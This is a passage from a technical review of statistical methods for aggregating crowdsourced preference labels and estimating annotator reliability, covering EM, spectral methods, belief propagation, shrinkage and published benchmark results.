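The error from pooling is therefore no more than about twice the error that an answer key for the repeated comparisons would give. Concentrating the extra labels on fewer comparisons would give each worker 500 overlaps on about 56 comparisons, but this would help little, because even an answer key for those 56 would leave an error of about 0.1.

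The developer can check whether the team resembles the three-expert case by measuring how often workers agree on the 5,000 repeated comparisons. An honest team with θ = 0.68 agrees on about 73% of them, with a sampling error below one percentage point. A team with three experts and 97 random clickers agrees on almost exactly 50%. The minimax bound covers both teams because it must hold for the hardest crowd, but the overall agreement rate is enough to rule out the second. It can't rule out one or two bad workers in a good team.

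The simulations also show that pooling evidence from all of a worker's peers reduces error. Triangular Estimation uses all the peers to find the sign of θ, but only two of them to find its size. In the crowd with 25 workers at θ = 0.3, two informative workers have a true C of 0.09, while the sampling error in each C is about 0.13. The algorithm looks for the largest C, so it often picks a pair that agreed by luck. EM uses evidence from all the peers, and after ten rounds its error was less than a third of Triangular Estimation's.

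Ma and colleagues pool directly. They choose the θ values that minimize the sum, over all pairs, of

Nᵢⱼ (Cᵢⱼ − θᵢθⱼ)²

where Nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons the pair shares and Cᵢⱼ is the observed value. A pair that shares 50 comparisons thus gets 50 times the weight of a pair that shares one. Their error bound does not capture the benefit of this, because it is proportional to the largest error in any single pair's C. With one shared comparison, that error can exceed 1. The bound also grows as the graph of shared comparisons gets closer to bipartite. The estimate of 0.13 for the team comes from ordinary sampling error, and none of these theorems guarantees it.

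### Accurate labels do not require accurate reliability estimates

Errors in the labels follow a different rule. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* studies a modified EM in which everyone labels everything. The share of wrong labels is at most

exp(−½ W max{q, D})

where q is the crowd quality (the average of θ²) and D is a divergence that grows as the workers' average accuracy moves away from one half. Adding workers to each comparison therefore makes the label error shrink exponentially. The paper's lower bounds have the same exponential form with different constants. The largest error in any worker's accuracy, by contrast, is at most

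2 √(log N / N)

The squared error in a worker's estimated accuracy is on average about p(1 − p)/N, where p is the worker's true accuracy and N is the number of comparisons they labeled. This is the same error the developer would get with an answer key. Doubling the number of workers on each comparison roughly squares the label error rate, but it can't make the estimate of one worker's accuracy better than an answer key would. Halving the error in that estimate requires about four times as many comparisons from that worker.

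These guarantees also require dense data. For 100 workers who are right 84% of the time, the conditions are met only with at least 450,000 comparisons, each labelled by every worker. The method's first step needs one answer to be more common than the other, so it fails if the developer has balanced the answers by shuffling the responses.

Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, derive exactly how fast the label error rate falls as workers are added. In the one-coin model, each additional worker with accuracy p eventually multiplies the error by about 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.73 when p is 84%. They also prove that rough estimates of reliability are enough to reach this rate, provided the estimates improve as the data grows. Reliability affects the labels only by setting the weight of each worker's vote. If the analyst mistakes a worker's accuracy of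 84% for 80%, the weight falls from 1.66 to 1.39, which changes the result only when the vote is close. If all workers are equally accurate, an unweighted majority vote is optimal and the analyst doesn't need to estimate reliability.

A project's final labels can therefore be very accurate even when its estimates of individual workers' accuracy are imprecise. If nine workers with 84% accuracy label each comparison, majority vote gets fewer than 1% wrong, but with only 21 labels per worker, each worker's estimated accuracy is still uncertain by about 8 percentage points.

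Adding a second label to each comparison does not make the chosen labels more accurate. Two workers who are each right 84% of the time are both wrong on 2.6% of comparisons and disagree on 26.9%. When they disagree, the developer can only guess and will be wrong half the time, so the total error is 2.6% + 13.4% = 16%, the same as with one worker. The developer does learn something from the second label about the workers and about which comparisons are doubtful.

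Bonald and Combes's simulations also include label errors. The third column shows the best result an analyst could get if they knew every worker's true θ.

| Crowd | Wrong labels, Triangular Estimation | Wrong labels, true θ known | Wrong labels, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 workers with θ = 0.3, 25 random clickers | 25.0% | 22.7% | 29.8% |
| Three informative workers, a = 0.55 | 28.4% | 28.4% | 44.1% |
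| Opposing camps, b = 1 | 19.2% | 18.1% | 47.2% |

In the second row, Triangular Estimation does as well as an analyst who knows every θ, yet more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. This is because 42% of the comparisons have no label from any of the three informative workers. Only random clickers labelled those comparisons, so better reliability estimates can't help with them.

Even a precise estimate of θ can mislead if workers' accuracy varies by type of item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates* gives an example, suggested by Nihar Shah, with one common type and one rare type. Half the workers are right 80% of the time on the common type and guess on the rare one, and the other half do the reverse. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 of them rare, the second group's overall accuracy is 50.3%, so a developer who trusted the estimates would conclude that the only workers who are good at the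 rare type were answering at random. EM gives their votes almost no weight and so does badly on the rare comparisons, while the error of a simple majority vote falls exponentially as workers are added.

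## What can be learned from workers who label few items?

A developer who needs more labels from an open crowd usually recruits more people, who each label about as much as everyone else. The dataset grows, but ℓ (the labels per comparison) and r (the comparisons per worker) stay small. The guarantees for spectral methods and EM don't apply here, because they require r to grow as the dataset does.

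### Passing scores between workers and comparisons

Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, designed an algorithm for this kind of data. The developer chooses ℓ and r and assigns comparisons to workers at random. The algorithm codes each label as +1 (first response better) or −1 (second response better). It then alternates between two calculations:

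- A comparison's score is the sum of its labels, each multiplied by the score of the worker who gave it.
- A worker's score is the sum of the worker's labels, each multiplied by the score of the comparison.

When the algorithm uses a comparison's score to assess a worker, it calculates that score without the worker's own label. Otherwise the label would count as evidence of its own correctness. Similarly, when the algorithm uses a worker's score to score a comparison, it calculates the worker's score without that comparison.

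Suppose every comparison has two labels and every worker starts with a score of 1. In the first round, a worker's score becomes their number of agreements with peers minus their number of disagreements. On one comparison, Ben chooses the first response and Anna the second. On his other five comparisons, Ben agreed with his peers four times and disagreed once, so his score is 3. Anna agreed twice and disagreed three times, so hers is −1. If a vote for the first response counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, the comparison's weighted total is 3 × (+1) + (−1) × (−1) = 4, which favours the first response, whereas a majority vote would be tied. In the next round, agreeing with a high scorer raises Ben's score more than agreeing with a low scorer.

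Apart from the omitted labels, this algorithm is the power method for finding a leading eigenvector, and the two gave nearly identical results in Karger and colleagues' simulations. The algorithm also needs the usual assumption that the workers' average θ is positive, because otherwise a solution with every inferred answer and the sign of every θ reversed fits equally well.

### The threshold

Each round adds evidence from more distant comparisons. A comparison has ℓ − 1 other workers, each of whom has labelled r − 1 other comparisons, so the number of comparisons that contribute to a score grows by a factor of (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) per round. But the evidence weakens with each step. If a worker has labelled two comparisons, whether the first label is right is only weak evidence of whether the second is. The average correlation between the correctness of the two labels is q, the crowd quality (the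 average of θ²).

The signal in a score therefore grows by a factor of q(ℓ − 1)(r − 1) per round. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow by only √((ℓ − 1)(r − 1)). The signal outgrows the errors if

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

Below this threshold, Karger and colleagues found in simulations that each additional round of message passing increased the share of wrong labels, so it was best to stop after the first round, which amounts to majority vote. Other algorithms, including EM, behaved similarly. The evidence that message passing does worse than majority vote below the threshold is mostly empirical, and the supporting analysis is non-rigorous, according to Ok and colleagues.

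If everyone is right 84% of the time, q is 0.46. With two labels per comparison, r − 1 must exceed 1/0.46², or about 4.7, so each worker must label at least six comparisons. If the crowd has one perfect worker for every nine who click at random, q is 0.1 and each worker must label at least 102. With one label per comparison, ℓ − 1 is zero, so no number of comparisons per worker is enough.

For the team of 100 and the open crowd of 5,000, only the 5,000 comparisons with a second label count. Each team member labels 100 of them, and each crowd worker labels two. The table shows (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² for both cases and for three published datasets, using average workloads.

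| Data | ℓ | r | If q = 0.46 | If q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, repeated comparisons | 2 | 100 | 21 | 0.99 |
| Open crowd, repeated comparisons | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| MultiPref | 4 | 184 | 116 | 5.5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 | 19 | 7.6 | 0.36 |
| PRISM | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The team is far above the threshold if its members are competent, and just below it if nine in ten of them click at random. The open crowd is below it in both cases. By chance, some crowd workers have four or five repeated comparisons and others have none. This unevenness roughly doubles the crowd's figure to 0.4, which is still below the threshold.

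The crowd would reach the threshold if the developer gave every worker six repeated comparisons instead of two. This would require repeating 15,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 and cost another $1,000 to $7,000 at the prices quoted earlier. It would be cheaper to give the existing 5,000 repeats to about 1,700 workers, six each, but the developer would learn nothing about the other 3,300.

The threshold predicted the results of two experiments fairly well. In simulations with 1,000 items, ℓ = r and q = 0.3, Karger and colleagues expected their algorithm to overtake majority vote when ℓ passed 4.3, and it did so at ℓ = 5. They also asked 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge which of two colours was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colours. They estimated q at about 0.175 and varied ℓ by using only some of the labels. The threshold predicted that the algorithm would beat majority vote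 from about five labels per item, but it needed about eight. The gap is not surprising because the theory describes very large datasets and this one had 50 items.

### What crossing the threshold gains

Write T for (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q². When T exceeds 1, Karger and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently large dataset, after enough rounds, the share of wrong labels is at most about

exp(−ℓq / 2σ²), where σ² = (3 + 1/(q(r − 1))) × T/(T − 1)

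Near the threshold, σ² becomes so large that the bound is useless. Because σ² is never below 3, the bound with q = 0.46 is better than guessing only if each comparison has at least ten labels. It therefore guarantees nothing for preference datasets with two, three or four labels per comparison.

The formula is more useful for comparing methods. If each worker labels enough comparisons, the algorithm reaches a given error rate with a number of labels per comparison proportional to 1/q. No method can improve on this scaling for the worst kind of crowd. Majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/q², which is ten times as many when q = 0.1, ignoring constants. But when r is small, the algorithm's guarantee also requires a number proportional to 1/q², because there is too little evidence to tell good workers from bad ones.

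Whether a method can improve on majority vote depends on how much the workers differ in reliability. If every worker is right 84% of the time, majority vote is already optimal. A crowd in which 46% of workers are perfect and 54% answer at random has practically the same q and the same threshold, but a method that finds the perfect workers can do much better than majority vote there.

### Belief propagation

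Karger and colleagues' algorithm is a special case of belief propagation, a general method for computing probabilities in a network by passing messages along its links. Belief propagation starts from a prior, an assumption about how accuracy varies across the crowd. It then computes the probability of each answer by averaging over all the accuracies each worker might have.

This averaging makes a difference when workers have few labels. Suppose half the crowd is right 90% of the time and the other half guesses, and one worker has given three labels that were all almost certainly right. EM without a prior would put this worker's accuracy at 100%. But a guesser gets three out of three right 12.5% of the time, compared with 73% for a good worker. This worker therefore has an 85% chance of being a good one, and their next label has an 84% chance of being right.

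Karger and colleagues' algorithm corresponds to a strange prior, in which half the workers are always right and the other half always wrong. It is remarkable that it works as well as it does. Ok and colleagues studied belief propagation with the correct prior and proved two results about very large datasets with randomly assigned comparisons:

- For any ℓ and r, belief propagation gets no more labels wrong than majority vote or Karger and colleagues' algorithm. A developer who doesn't know q, and so can't tell which side of the threshold the data is on, can use it in either case.
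- If ℓ is larger than some constant, which depends on r and on the crowd, no method at all gets fewer labels wrong.

The proof relies on sparse random assignments having few short loops. A path from one comparison to its workers, then to their other comparisons, rarely returns to its starting point within a few steps. Belief propagation gives exact probabilities in a network with no loops. The proof then shows that distant evidence has little effect.

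Ok and colleagues don't prove their optimality result for small ℓ, the case that matters most for preference data. After k rounds, the theorem guarantees an error rate within 2^(1−k) of the best possible, where k can be at most log log N. For 100,000 comparisons, log log N is 2.4 using natural logarithms, so k is at most 2 and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is within 50 percentage points of the best possible. Ok and colleagues also assume that all comparisons are equally hard, that there are two possible labels, and that the analyst knows the true prior.

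The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Ok and colleagues simulated 200 items and compared belief propagation with an oracle, an idealized method that also knows some of the true answers. In one crowd, half the workers were right 90% of the time, a quarter guessed, and a quarter were right only 10% of the time. Belief propagation came very close to the oracle for all the values of ℓ and r they tried. A version that estimates the prior from the data did almost as well after two rounds of estimation. It also came close to the oracle on two sets of real labels, including the colour judgments. Karger and colleagues' algorithm did poorly on the other set, in which 76 workers put events in order, because the data was below the threshold.

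### When the information exists but message passing misses it

Belief propagation is not always optimal. In *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing*, Schmidt and Zdeborová (2018) studied crowds in which nearly everyone clicks at random. They started with a simplified case in which each worker labels a fixed share of all comparisons, but even the informative workers are only slightly better or worse than chance. There, they could calculate both the error of the best possible method and that of a simplified form of belief propagation.

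Message passing matches the best possible method when the labels have little noise, and no method can beat guessing when they have a lot. Between these levels there is sometimes a hard region, where the labels contain enough information to recover many of the answers but message passing fails to recover them. An exhaustive search could, but with 10,000 comparisons it would have to check 2^10,000 possible sets of answers.

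In one example, 2% of workers were informative, half of them honest and half inverters. Within the hard region, message passing with an ordinary start gave no information about the workers. When Schmidt and Zdeborová started it from the true answers instead, it converged to a solution with a much lower error. EM's result also depends on its starting point, but here the better start requires knowing the answers.

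The hard region exists only if informative workers are rare. With four comparisons for every worker in the crowd, they must make up less than about 8% of it, and with four workers for every comparison, less than about 5%. The region shrinks or disappears if honest workers outnumber inverters, or if one answer is correct more often than the other. (A developer who shuffles the two responses gives up that second advantage.)

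Schmidt and Zdeborová then tested belief propagation itself on sparse data, with 10,000 comparisons and 10,000 workers, of whom 1% were informative. It again converged to different solutions depending on where it started, so it must be suboptimal for some amounts of data. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ok and colleagues, which requires a large enough ℓ.

The overall agreement rate on repeated comparisons shows whether this problem is likely, just as it shows whether a crowd is clicking at random. The hard region may matter for an open crowd with many bots, but not for a good team with one saboteur.

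### More workers do not make one worker's θ more precise

All these results concern the share of correct labels. The evidence about each worker's θ is still limited to r labels. For a worker who is right 84% of the time and has the six comparisons needed to cross the threshold, the typical error in θ would be 0.3 even with an answer key, regardless of the size of the crowd.

Suppose the developer has an answer key and trusts everyone who gets at least five of the six right. This rule would reject 25% of honest workers who are 84% accurate and accept 11% of random clickers. It would do worse without the answer key. Six labels are far too few to detect someone who reverses one label in ten.

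### Shrinking estimates towards the crowd's average

A few labels provide little evidence about a worker's reliability, so it makes sense to combine them with what the developer knows about the crowd. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018). A pooled model treats all annotators as equally able. An unpooled model, such as the original Dawid–Skene model, estimates each annotator's ability separately. A partially pooled, or hierarchical, model assumes that annotators' abilities come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data, and pulls each person's estimate towards the average.

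Paun and colleagues recommend partial pooling especially when annotators have labelled few items. In one of their datasets, from a game in which players label phrases in texts, players had labelled 147 items on average, but the median player had labelled only 13.

The simplest version of partial pooling is a weighted average:

estimate = ω × (worker's own result) + (1 − ω) × (crowd average), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

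Here τ² is the variance of true reliability across workers, and V is the sampling variance of the worker's own result. Workers with more data have a smaller V, so their own results get more weight.

The table applies this to the team and the open crowd, assuming θ has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The worker's own result comes from comparing their agreement rate with the rate expected for peers of average reliability.

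| Worker | Overlaps | Agreed with peers | Own result for θ | ω | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 2 | Both times | 1.47 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Crowd worker | 2 | Neither time | −1.47 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Team member | 100 | 50 times | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Team member | 100 | 27 times | −0.68 | 0.70 | −0.27 |

Before shrinkage, the crowd workers' estimates fall outside the possible range of θ, which is −1 to 1. After shrinkage, the worker who disagreed with both peers is rated only slightly less reliable than the one who agreed with both, which is reasonable given only two overlaps each.

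The last row shows a weakness of shrinkage. A team member who agrees with peers on only 27% of comparisons is almost certainly an inverter with θ = −0.68, but shrinkage moves the estimate more than halfway to zero. The formula works best if reliability follows a bell curve, and on this bell curve an inverter would be nearly seven standard deviations from the average. Shrinkage reduces the average error across the crowd but makes rare inverters look less harmful than they are. A prior that allows for a small, separate group of inverters would avoid this.

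*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) explains why shrinkage also helps choose the right labels. If a method treats wrong estimates of workers' reliability as certain, it gives some workers far too much weight, and the result resembles picking one worker at random for each item, which is usually worse than majority vote. Shrinkage makes the weights more equal when data is scarce, so the method works more like majority vote. In the paper's simulations, the reliability estimates were close together with two labels per item and spread out with six.

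Shejole and colleagues also use a prior in their reward-learning method. They assume that workers' competence follows a bell curve, which helps keep the estimates numerically stable. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, the field has moved from separate estimates towards partial pooling.

Preference data also provide evidence, though about how people use a rating scale and not whether their labels are correct. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used the 0–100 ratings that PRISM's annotators gave to responses, and predicted each person's ratings by adjusting a reward model's scores to that person's habits, such as rating everything high or using only part of the scale. Compared with one adjustment for everybody, separate adjustments for each of 1,394 people reduced the prediction error by 7.0%, and shrinking these adjustments towards the average reduced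 it by 8.6%. The shrunken version was better for 77% of the annotators. Raj left out the few people with fewer than six ratings, but a main advantage of shrinkage is that a project can keep workers who have labelled few items.

### Estimating how reliability varies across the crowd

A developer may want to know how many bad workers there are, even if identifying them is impossible. This problem is older than crowdsourcing. In the 1960s the psychologist F. M. Lord wanted to estimate how ability varied among people who had each taken a short test.

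*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example in which someone flips each of a large number of coins twice. About a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land once each way. Biased coins would produce more matching pairs, so nearly all the coins must be fair, even though a coin that landed heads twice might seem biased on its own.

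The same reasoning applies to workers. Suppose each worker in a large crowd labels two comparisons whose correct answers the developer knows. Here are three crowds with an average accuracy of 75%:

| | Everyone is right 75% of the time | Half are always right, half guess | 90% are right five times in six, 10% are always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with both labels right | 56.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
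| Workers with one right | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Workers with neither right | 6.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Workers with three out of three right, if there were a third | 42.2% | 56.3% | 52.1% |

With 5,000 workers, the developer could easily tell the first crowd from the other two. But two answers per worker reveal only the mean and variance of accuracy, which are the same in the second and third crowds. To learn whether the bad workers are guessing or deliberately choosing the wrong response, the developer would need a third answer from each worker, however many workers there were.

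Tian and colleagues prove that, in general, t answers per worker determine only the first t moments of the distribution of workers' accuracies (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a worker's accuracy). They measure the error of an estimated distribution as the average distance the accuracies would have to move to match the true distribution. However large the crowd is, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), which is 12.5 percentage points when t = 2. Their method has an error of order 1/t if the crowd is large enough. Using the workers' observed scores as the estimate gives an error of order 1/√t, because luck makes the scores vary more than true accuracy does.

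Their method estimates the moments and then looks for a distribution that matches them. It fails when t exceeds about the logarithm of the number of workers, because the higher moments become too noisy. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, avoid this by choosing the distribution that makes the observed scores most probable. They prove that this has the best possible order of error for small t, and also for larger t, where the error is of order 1/√(t log W) for W workers. The result for larger t assumes very large crowds. Ignoring constants, 21 answers per worker would require about 900,000 workers, though Vinayak and colleagues expect far fewer to be enough.

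These methods need known answers, but the same idea also works with overlaps. Under the one-coin model, if workers meet their peers at random, the overall agreement rate is (1 + m²)/2, where m is the average θ, so the agreement rate gives m². If an agreement counts as +1 and a disagreement as −1, the product of a worker's two results, averaged over workers with two overlaps, is qm², where q is the average θ². Dividing by m² gives q, and q − m² is the variance of θ across the crowd.

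Suppose 10% of the open crowd are inverters with θ = −0.68 and everyone else has θ = 0.68. Then m is 0.54, q is 0.46 and the variance of θ is 0.17. The crowd has about 10,000 pairs of overlaps that share a worker, which is enough to estimate the variance to within about 0.05. The developer could therefore see that the workers differ widely, even though the crowd is below the threshold for message passing. If only 1% were inverters, the variance would be 0.02, which is too small to detect.

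Tian and colleagues point out that the estimated distribution can serve as a prior for judging individuals. In the crowd with 10% inverters, among workers with exactly two overlaps, 47% of inverters and 10% of honest workers disagree with their peer both times. But honest workers outnumber inverters nine to one, so only about a third of the workers who disagreed twice would be inverters. A developer who dismissed them all would dismiss about two honest workers for every inverter.

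## Have the estimates been checked against real workers?

In a simulation, researchers set each worker's reliability, so they can check an estimate against the true value, but with real workers they have to measure that value first. In the main theoretical papers, Zhang and colleagues and Bonald and Combes reported errors in reliability only for simulated workers. On real data, they counted the labels that each method got wrong. This is a weak test of the reliability estimates, because a project's labels can be accurate even when its estimates of individual workers are poor.

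Bonald and Combes say they had no information about the workers' reliability. But their datasets include the correct answers, so anyone could measure each worker's accuracy by checking their labels against those answers. For workers with only about 20 labels, this measurement would typically be off by about 8 percentage points.

### How many labels did each method get wrong?

Zhang and colleagues used five datasets, in which workers identified birds, judged whether one sentence follows from another (textual entailment), assessed documents for a search-engine competition (TREC), sorted dogs into four breeds, and rated web search results on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of items whose inferred label was wrong.

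| Data | Labels per item | Labels per worker | Majority vote | EM, majority-vote start | EM, spectral start | Karger and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39 | 108 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 49 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 39.8% |
| TREC documents | 4.6 | 116 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Dogs | 9.1 | 141 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 31.7% |
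| Web search | 5.8 | 88 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% | 42.9% |

EM beat majority vote on all five datasets, by 3 to 14 percentage points. Its starting point hardly mattered. Karger and colleagues' method did worse than majority vote on four of the five.

Bonald and Combes got less encouraging results. They used six datasets, four of which overlap with Zhang and colleagues', and, where workers had more than two choices, merged the answers into two groups.

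| Data | Labels per item | Labels per worker | Majority vote | Spectral start, ten rounds of EM | Triangular Estimation | Dalvi and colleagues' second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39 | 108 | 24% | 28% | 18% | 29% |
| Dogs | 10 | 74 | 18% | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Duchenne (smiles) | 7.7 | 19 | 28% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 49 | 10% | 16% | 38% | 89% |
| Order of events | 10 | 61 | 6% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
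| Web search | 5.9 | 88 | 14% | 6% | 3% | 14% |

Bonald and Combes conclude that no method clearly beat majority vote except on the bird and web-search data. On the smile data, where workers gave an average of 19 labels each, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, every method they tried came within two points of majority vote, or about three items.

On textual entailment, their own method, Triangular Estimation, got 38% of labels wrong. At least three-quarters of the workers had labelled exactly 20 of the 800 items, so many pairs shared no items. To estimate a worker's θ, the algorithm relies on the two peers with the most extreme C (their rescaled agreement rate with each other). Here, those peers could be two people who agreed on the few items they shared. If either peer shares no items with the worker, the algorithm sets the missing C to zero, estimates θ as zero and gives the worker's votes no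 weight. This probably explains much of the 38%.

The 89% error looks like the mirror solution. Reversing every answer would leave 11% wrong, close to majority vote's error rate, and the same method got only 9% wrong on this data in Zhang and colleagues' test. Karger and colleagues' method got 40% wrong in one paper and 50% in the other, although the data appears to be well above the method's threshold. With ten labels per item and 20 per worker, (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² exceeds 1 whenever crowd quality q is above 0.08. But the threshold assumes random assignment, and these workers seem to have taken items in batches of 20.

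The error rate also depends on how EM is implemented. On textual entailment, with the same number of workers and labels, EM got 7% wrong in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 16% wrong in Bonald and Combes's. Zhang and colleagues ran EM until the estimates settled, whereas Bonald and Combes stopped after ten rounds, by which time the error had halved from 32% after the first. On the birds, however, extra rounds raised Bonald and Combes's error from 20% to 28%. They may have fitted a one-coin model, which gives each worker a single accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues fitted full confusion matrices and got 10% wrong. If people tend to mistake one species for the other more than the reverse, a one-coin model can get worse as EM fits it more closely.

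### Why leave out workers with fewer than ten labels?

Bonald and Combes got even these results only after removing every worker with fewer than ten labels. In preliminary tests that included those workers, none of the methods consistently matched majority vote. They attribute this to the noise those workers add, and note that the theory always assumes workers have labelled enough items.

The formula for weighting votes shows how a few labels can do so much damage. The best weight for a worker's vote is

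ln[(1 + θ)/(1 − θ)]

which is 1.66 for a worker who is right 84% of the time and infinite for one who is always right. Someone who has labelled three items and agreed with everybody may get an estimated θ of 1, and then outvotes any number of experienced workers. Majority vote can't make this mistake.

The cutoff is based on the number of labels, but the estimates depend on overlaps. Ten labels come with about 49 overlaps in the web-search data and 380 in the bird data. PRISM's median worker, with 19 labels, would pass the cutoff with no overlaps. A typical member of the open crowd of 5,000 would also pass, with 21 labels but only two on repeated comparisons. A cutoff of ten repeated comparisons would probably remove the entire crowd, but it would not affect the team of 100, whose members have about 100 repeated comparisons each.

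Removing annotators with few labels is reasonable for a researcher who only wants better labels, but it doesn't help a developer who suspects one of those annotators. It also rewards a saboteur for spreading the work over several accounts.

### Comparing estimated with measured accuracy

Paun and colleagues compared estimates for individual annotators with the correct answers. They fitted six models to four datasets, three from paid crowdwork and one, Phrase Detectives, from an online game.

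| Data | Annotators | Labels per item | Fewest labels per annotator | Median | Mean | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 34 | 10 | 17 | 20 | 52 | 177 |
| Textual entailment | 164 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 49 | 800 |
| Order of events | 76 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 61 | 462 |
| Phrase Detectives | 294 | 7 on average | 1 | 13 | 147 | 3,395 |

Bonald and Combes also used two of these datasets. Every annotator in those two had at least ten labels, so the cutoff removed no one and can't have prevented the failure on textual entailment. In Phrase Detectives, the cutoff would remove between a quarter and a half of the players.

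For each model, Paun and colleagues calculated the share of an annotator's labels that matched the model's inferred answers and the share that matched the correct answers. They used the correlation between the two shares as their test. This is much closer to what a developer needs than a count of wrong labels, but it is easier to pass than it sounds, because both shares come from the same labels and luck affects them equally. Suppose a worker whose long-run accuracy is 84% happens to get 19 out of 20 items right. If the inferred answers are mostly correct, both shares will be near 95%, about 11 points above the worker's long-run accuracy.

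In Zhang and colleagues' test on textual entailment, EM inferred the wrong answer for about 7% of items, or one or two of a typical worker's 20 labels. The share of a worker's labels that match EM's answers can therefore differ from the share that match the correct answers by only about 7 points on average. That is less than the 8 points of error due to luck, which the comparison cannot detect. The correlation could also be high even if the model overestimated every worker by the same amount. A stricter test would estimate a worker's reliability from some items and check it against the correct answers on others.

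Paun and colleagues' test of prediction is closer to this. They divided each annotator's labels into five parts, fitted the models to four of them, and measured the probability the models gave to the labels in the fifth. This requires no correct answers, which helps when even experts disagree. But the score is summed over labels, so busy annotators dominate it. In Phrase Detectives, the less active half of the players supplied under 5% of the labels, so a model could estimate the reliability of all of them badly with little effect on its score.

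Paun and colleagues found that models with separate parameters for each annotator generally did better than models without them, but models that estimated each annotator independently could overfit.

Phrase Detectives also records which players confessed to spamming and which were established good players, and Paun and colleagues used these records to interpret the models' estimates. Such data rarely include known offenders, who make a direct check possible, but confessed spammers are a poor substitute for saboteurs. One of the models, MACE, assumes an annotator either gives the correct answer or follows a habit, such as always choosing the first option. When two answers are equally common, a MACE annotator with credibility c is right (1 + c)/2 of the time. Credibility therefore corresponds to θ, except that it can't be negative. However many labels it has, MACE can at best treat an inverter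 as a spammer with zero credibility. The Dawid–Skene model can represent inverters, and Paun and colleagues cite earlier work that identified adversarial annotators from their confusion matrices.

### When the raters disagree about the answer

These datasets mostly concern questions with a correct answer. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the Dawid–Skene model to a more subjective question, whether a conversation with an AI system is safe. The 172 raters in the DICES-990 dataset each rated about 40% of its 990 conversations on average, while the 123 raters in DICES-350 each rated about 94% of its 350. If the model failed only on DICES-990, missing ratings could be the cause, but if it failed on both, the cause would more likely be its assumption that each conversation has one true answer.

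Kohli kept 3 to 20 ratings per conversation and compared two ways of estimating how all the raters had split between answers. One was the share of the kept ratings that were "unsafe", and the other was the probability the Dawid–Skene model assigned to each answer. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each estimate and the full set of ratings, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Ratings per conversation | DICES-990, simple shares | DICES-990, Dawid–Skene | DICES-350, simple shares | DICES-350, Dawid–Skene |
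|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

The Dawid–Skene model did worse everywhere. It gave its answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350. Such high probabilities are appropriate if every conversation has one true answer. When 20 raters who are each right 70% of the time split 14 to 6, the majority has a 99.9% probability of being correct. But the model then counts the other six as mistaken, even if they thought carefully and have a different standard of safety.

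The contrast between the two datasets is weaker than it looks, because Kohli reduced both to a few ratings per conversation. If Kohli selected the ratings separately for each conversation, the supposedly dense dataset had only about 28 ratings per rater at ten per conversation, compared with 58 in the sparse one. The effect of adding ratings is better evidence, because a shortage of labels would not produce the pattern Kohli found. Going from 3 to 20 ratings per conversation brought the simple shares about ten times closer to the full ratings, but brought the Dawid–Skene results only slightly closer on one dataset and moved them further away on the other.

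Kohli acknowledges that the comparison penalizes the model for not reproducing splits between raters, when it is designed to find a single answer. The study also did not test the estimates for individual raters, but they still give reason for caution about screening raters this way. The model estimated that raters recognized an unsafe conversation 78–83% of the time but a safe one only 50–61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli interprets this as the model treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

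To tell dissent from error, the developer needs to know which items are contested, and that takes many labels per item. Kohli measured this on sentence pairs each judged by 100 people. Disagreement among three of them correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement among all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with ten people and 0.85 with 20.

### Weighting preference data by reliability

Huang and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene model on preference comparisons. On MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, the annotators' reliability scores averaged 0.65, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8.

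Huang and colleagues investigated the few annotators who scored below 0.4, the ones a developer looking for saboteurs would naturally check first, and found that most had labelled very few comparisons. The scoring rule makes scores based on so few labels even less reliable, because it gives equal weight to accuracy on wins for the first response, wins for the second, and ties, even if one of the three is based on a single comparison. Suppose an annotator correctly picks the winner in nine comparisons and picks a side in a tenth that was really a tie. The annotator is right 90% of the time but scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67.

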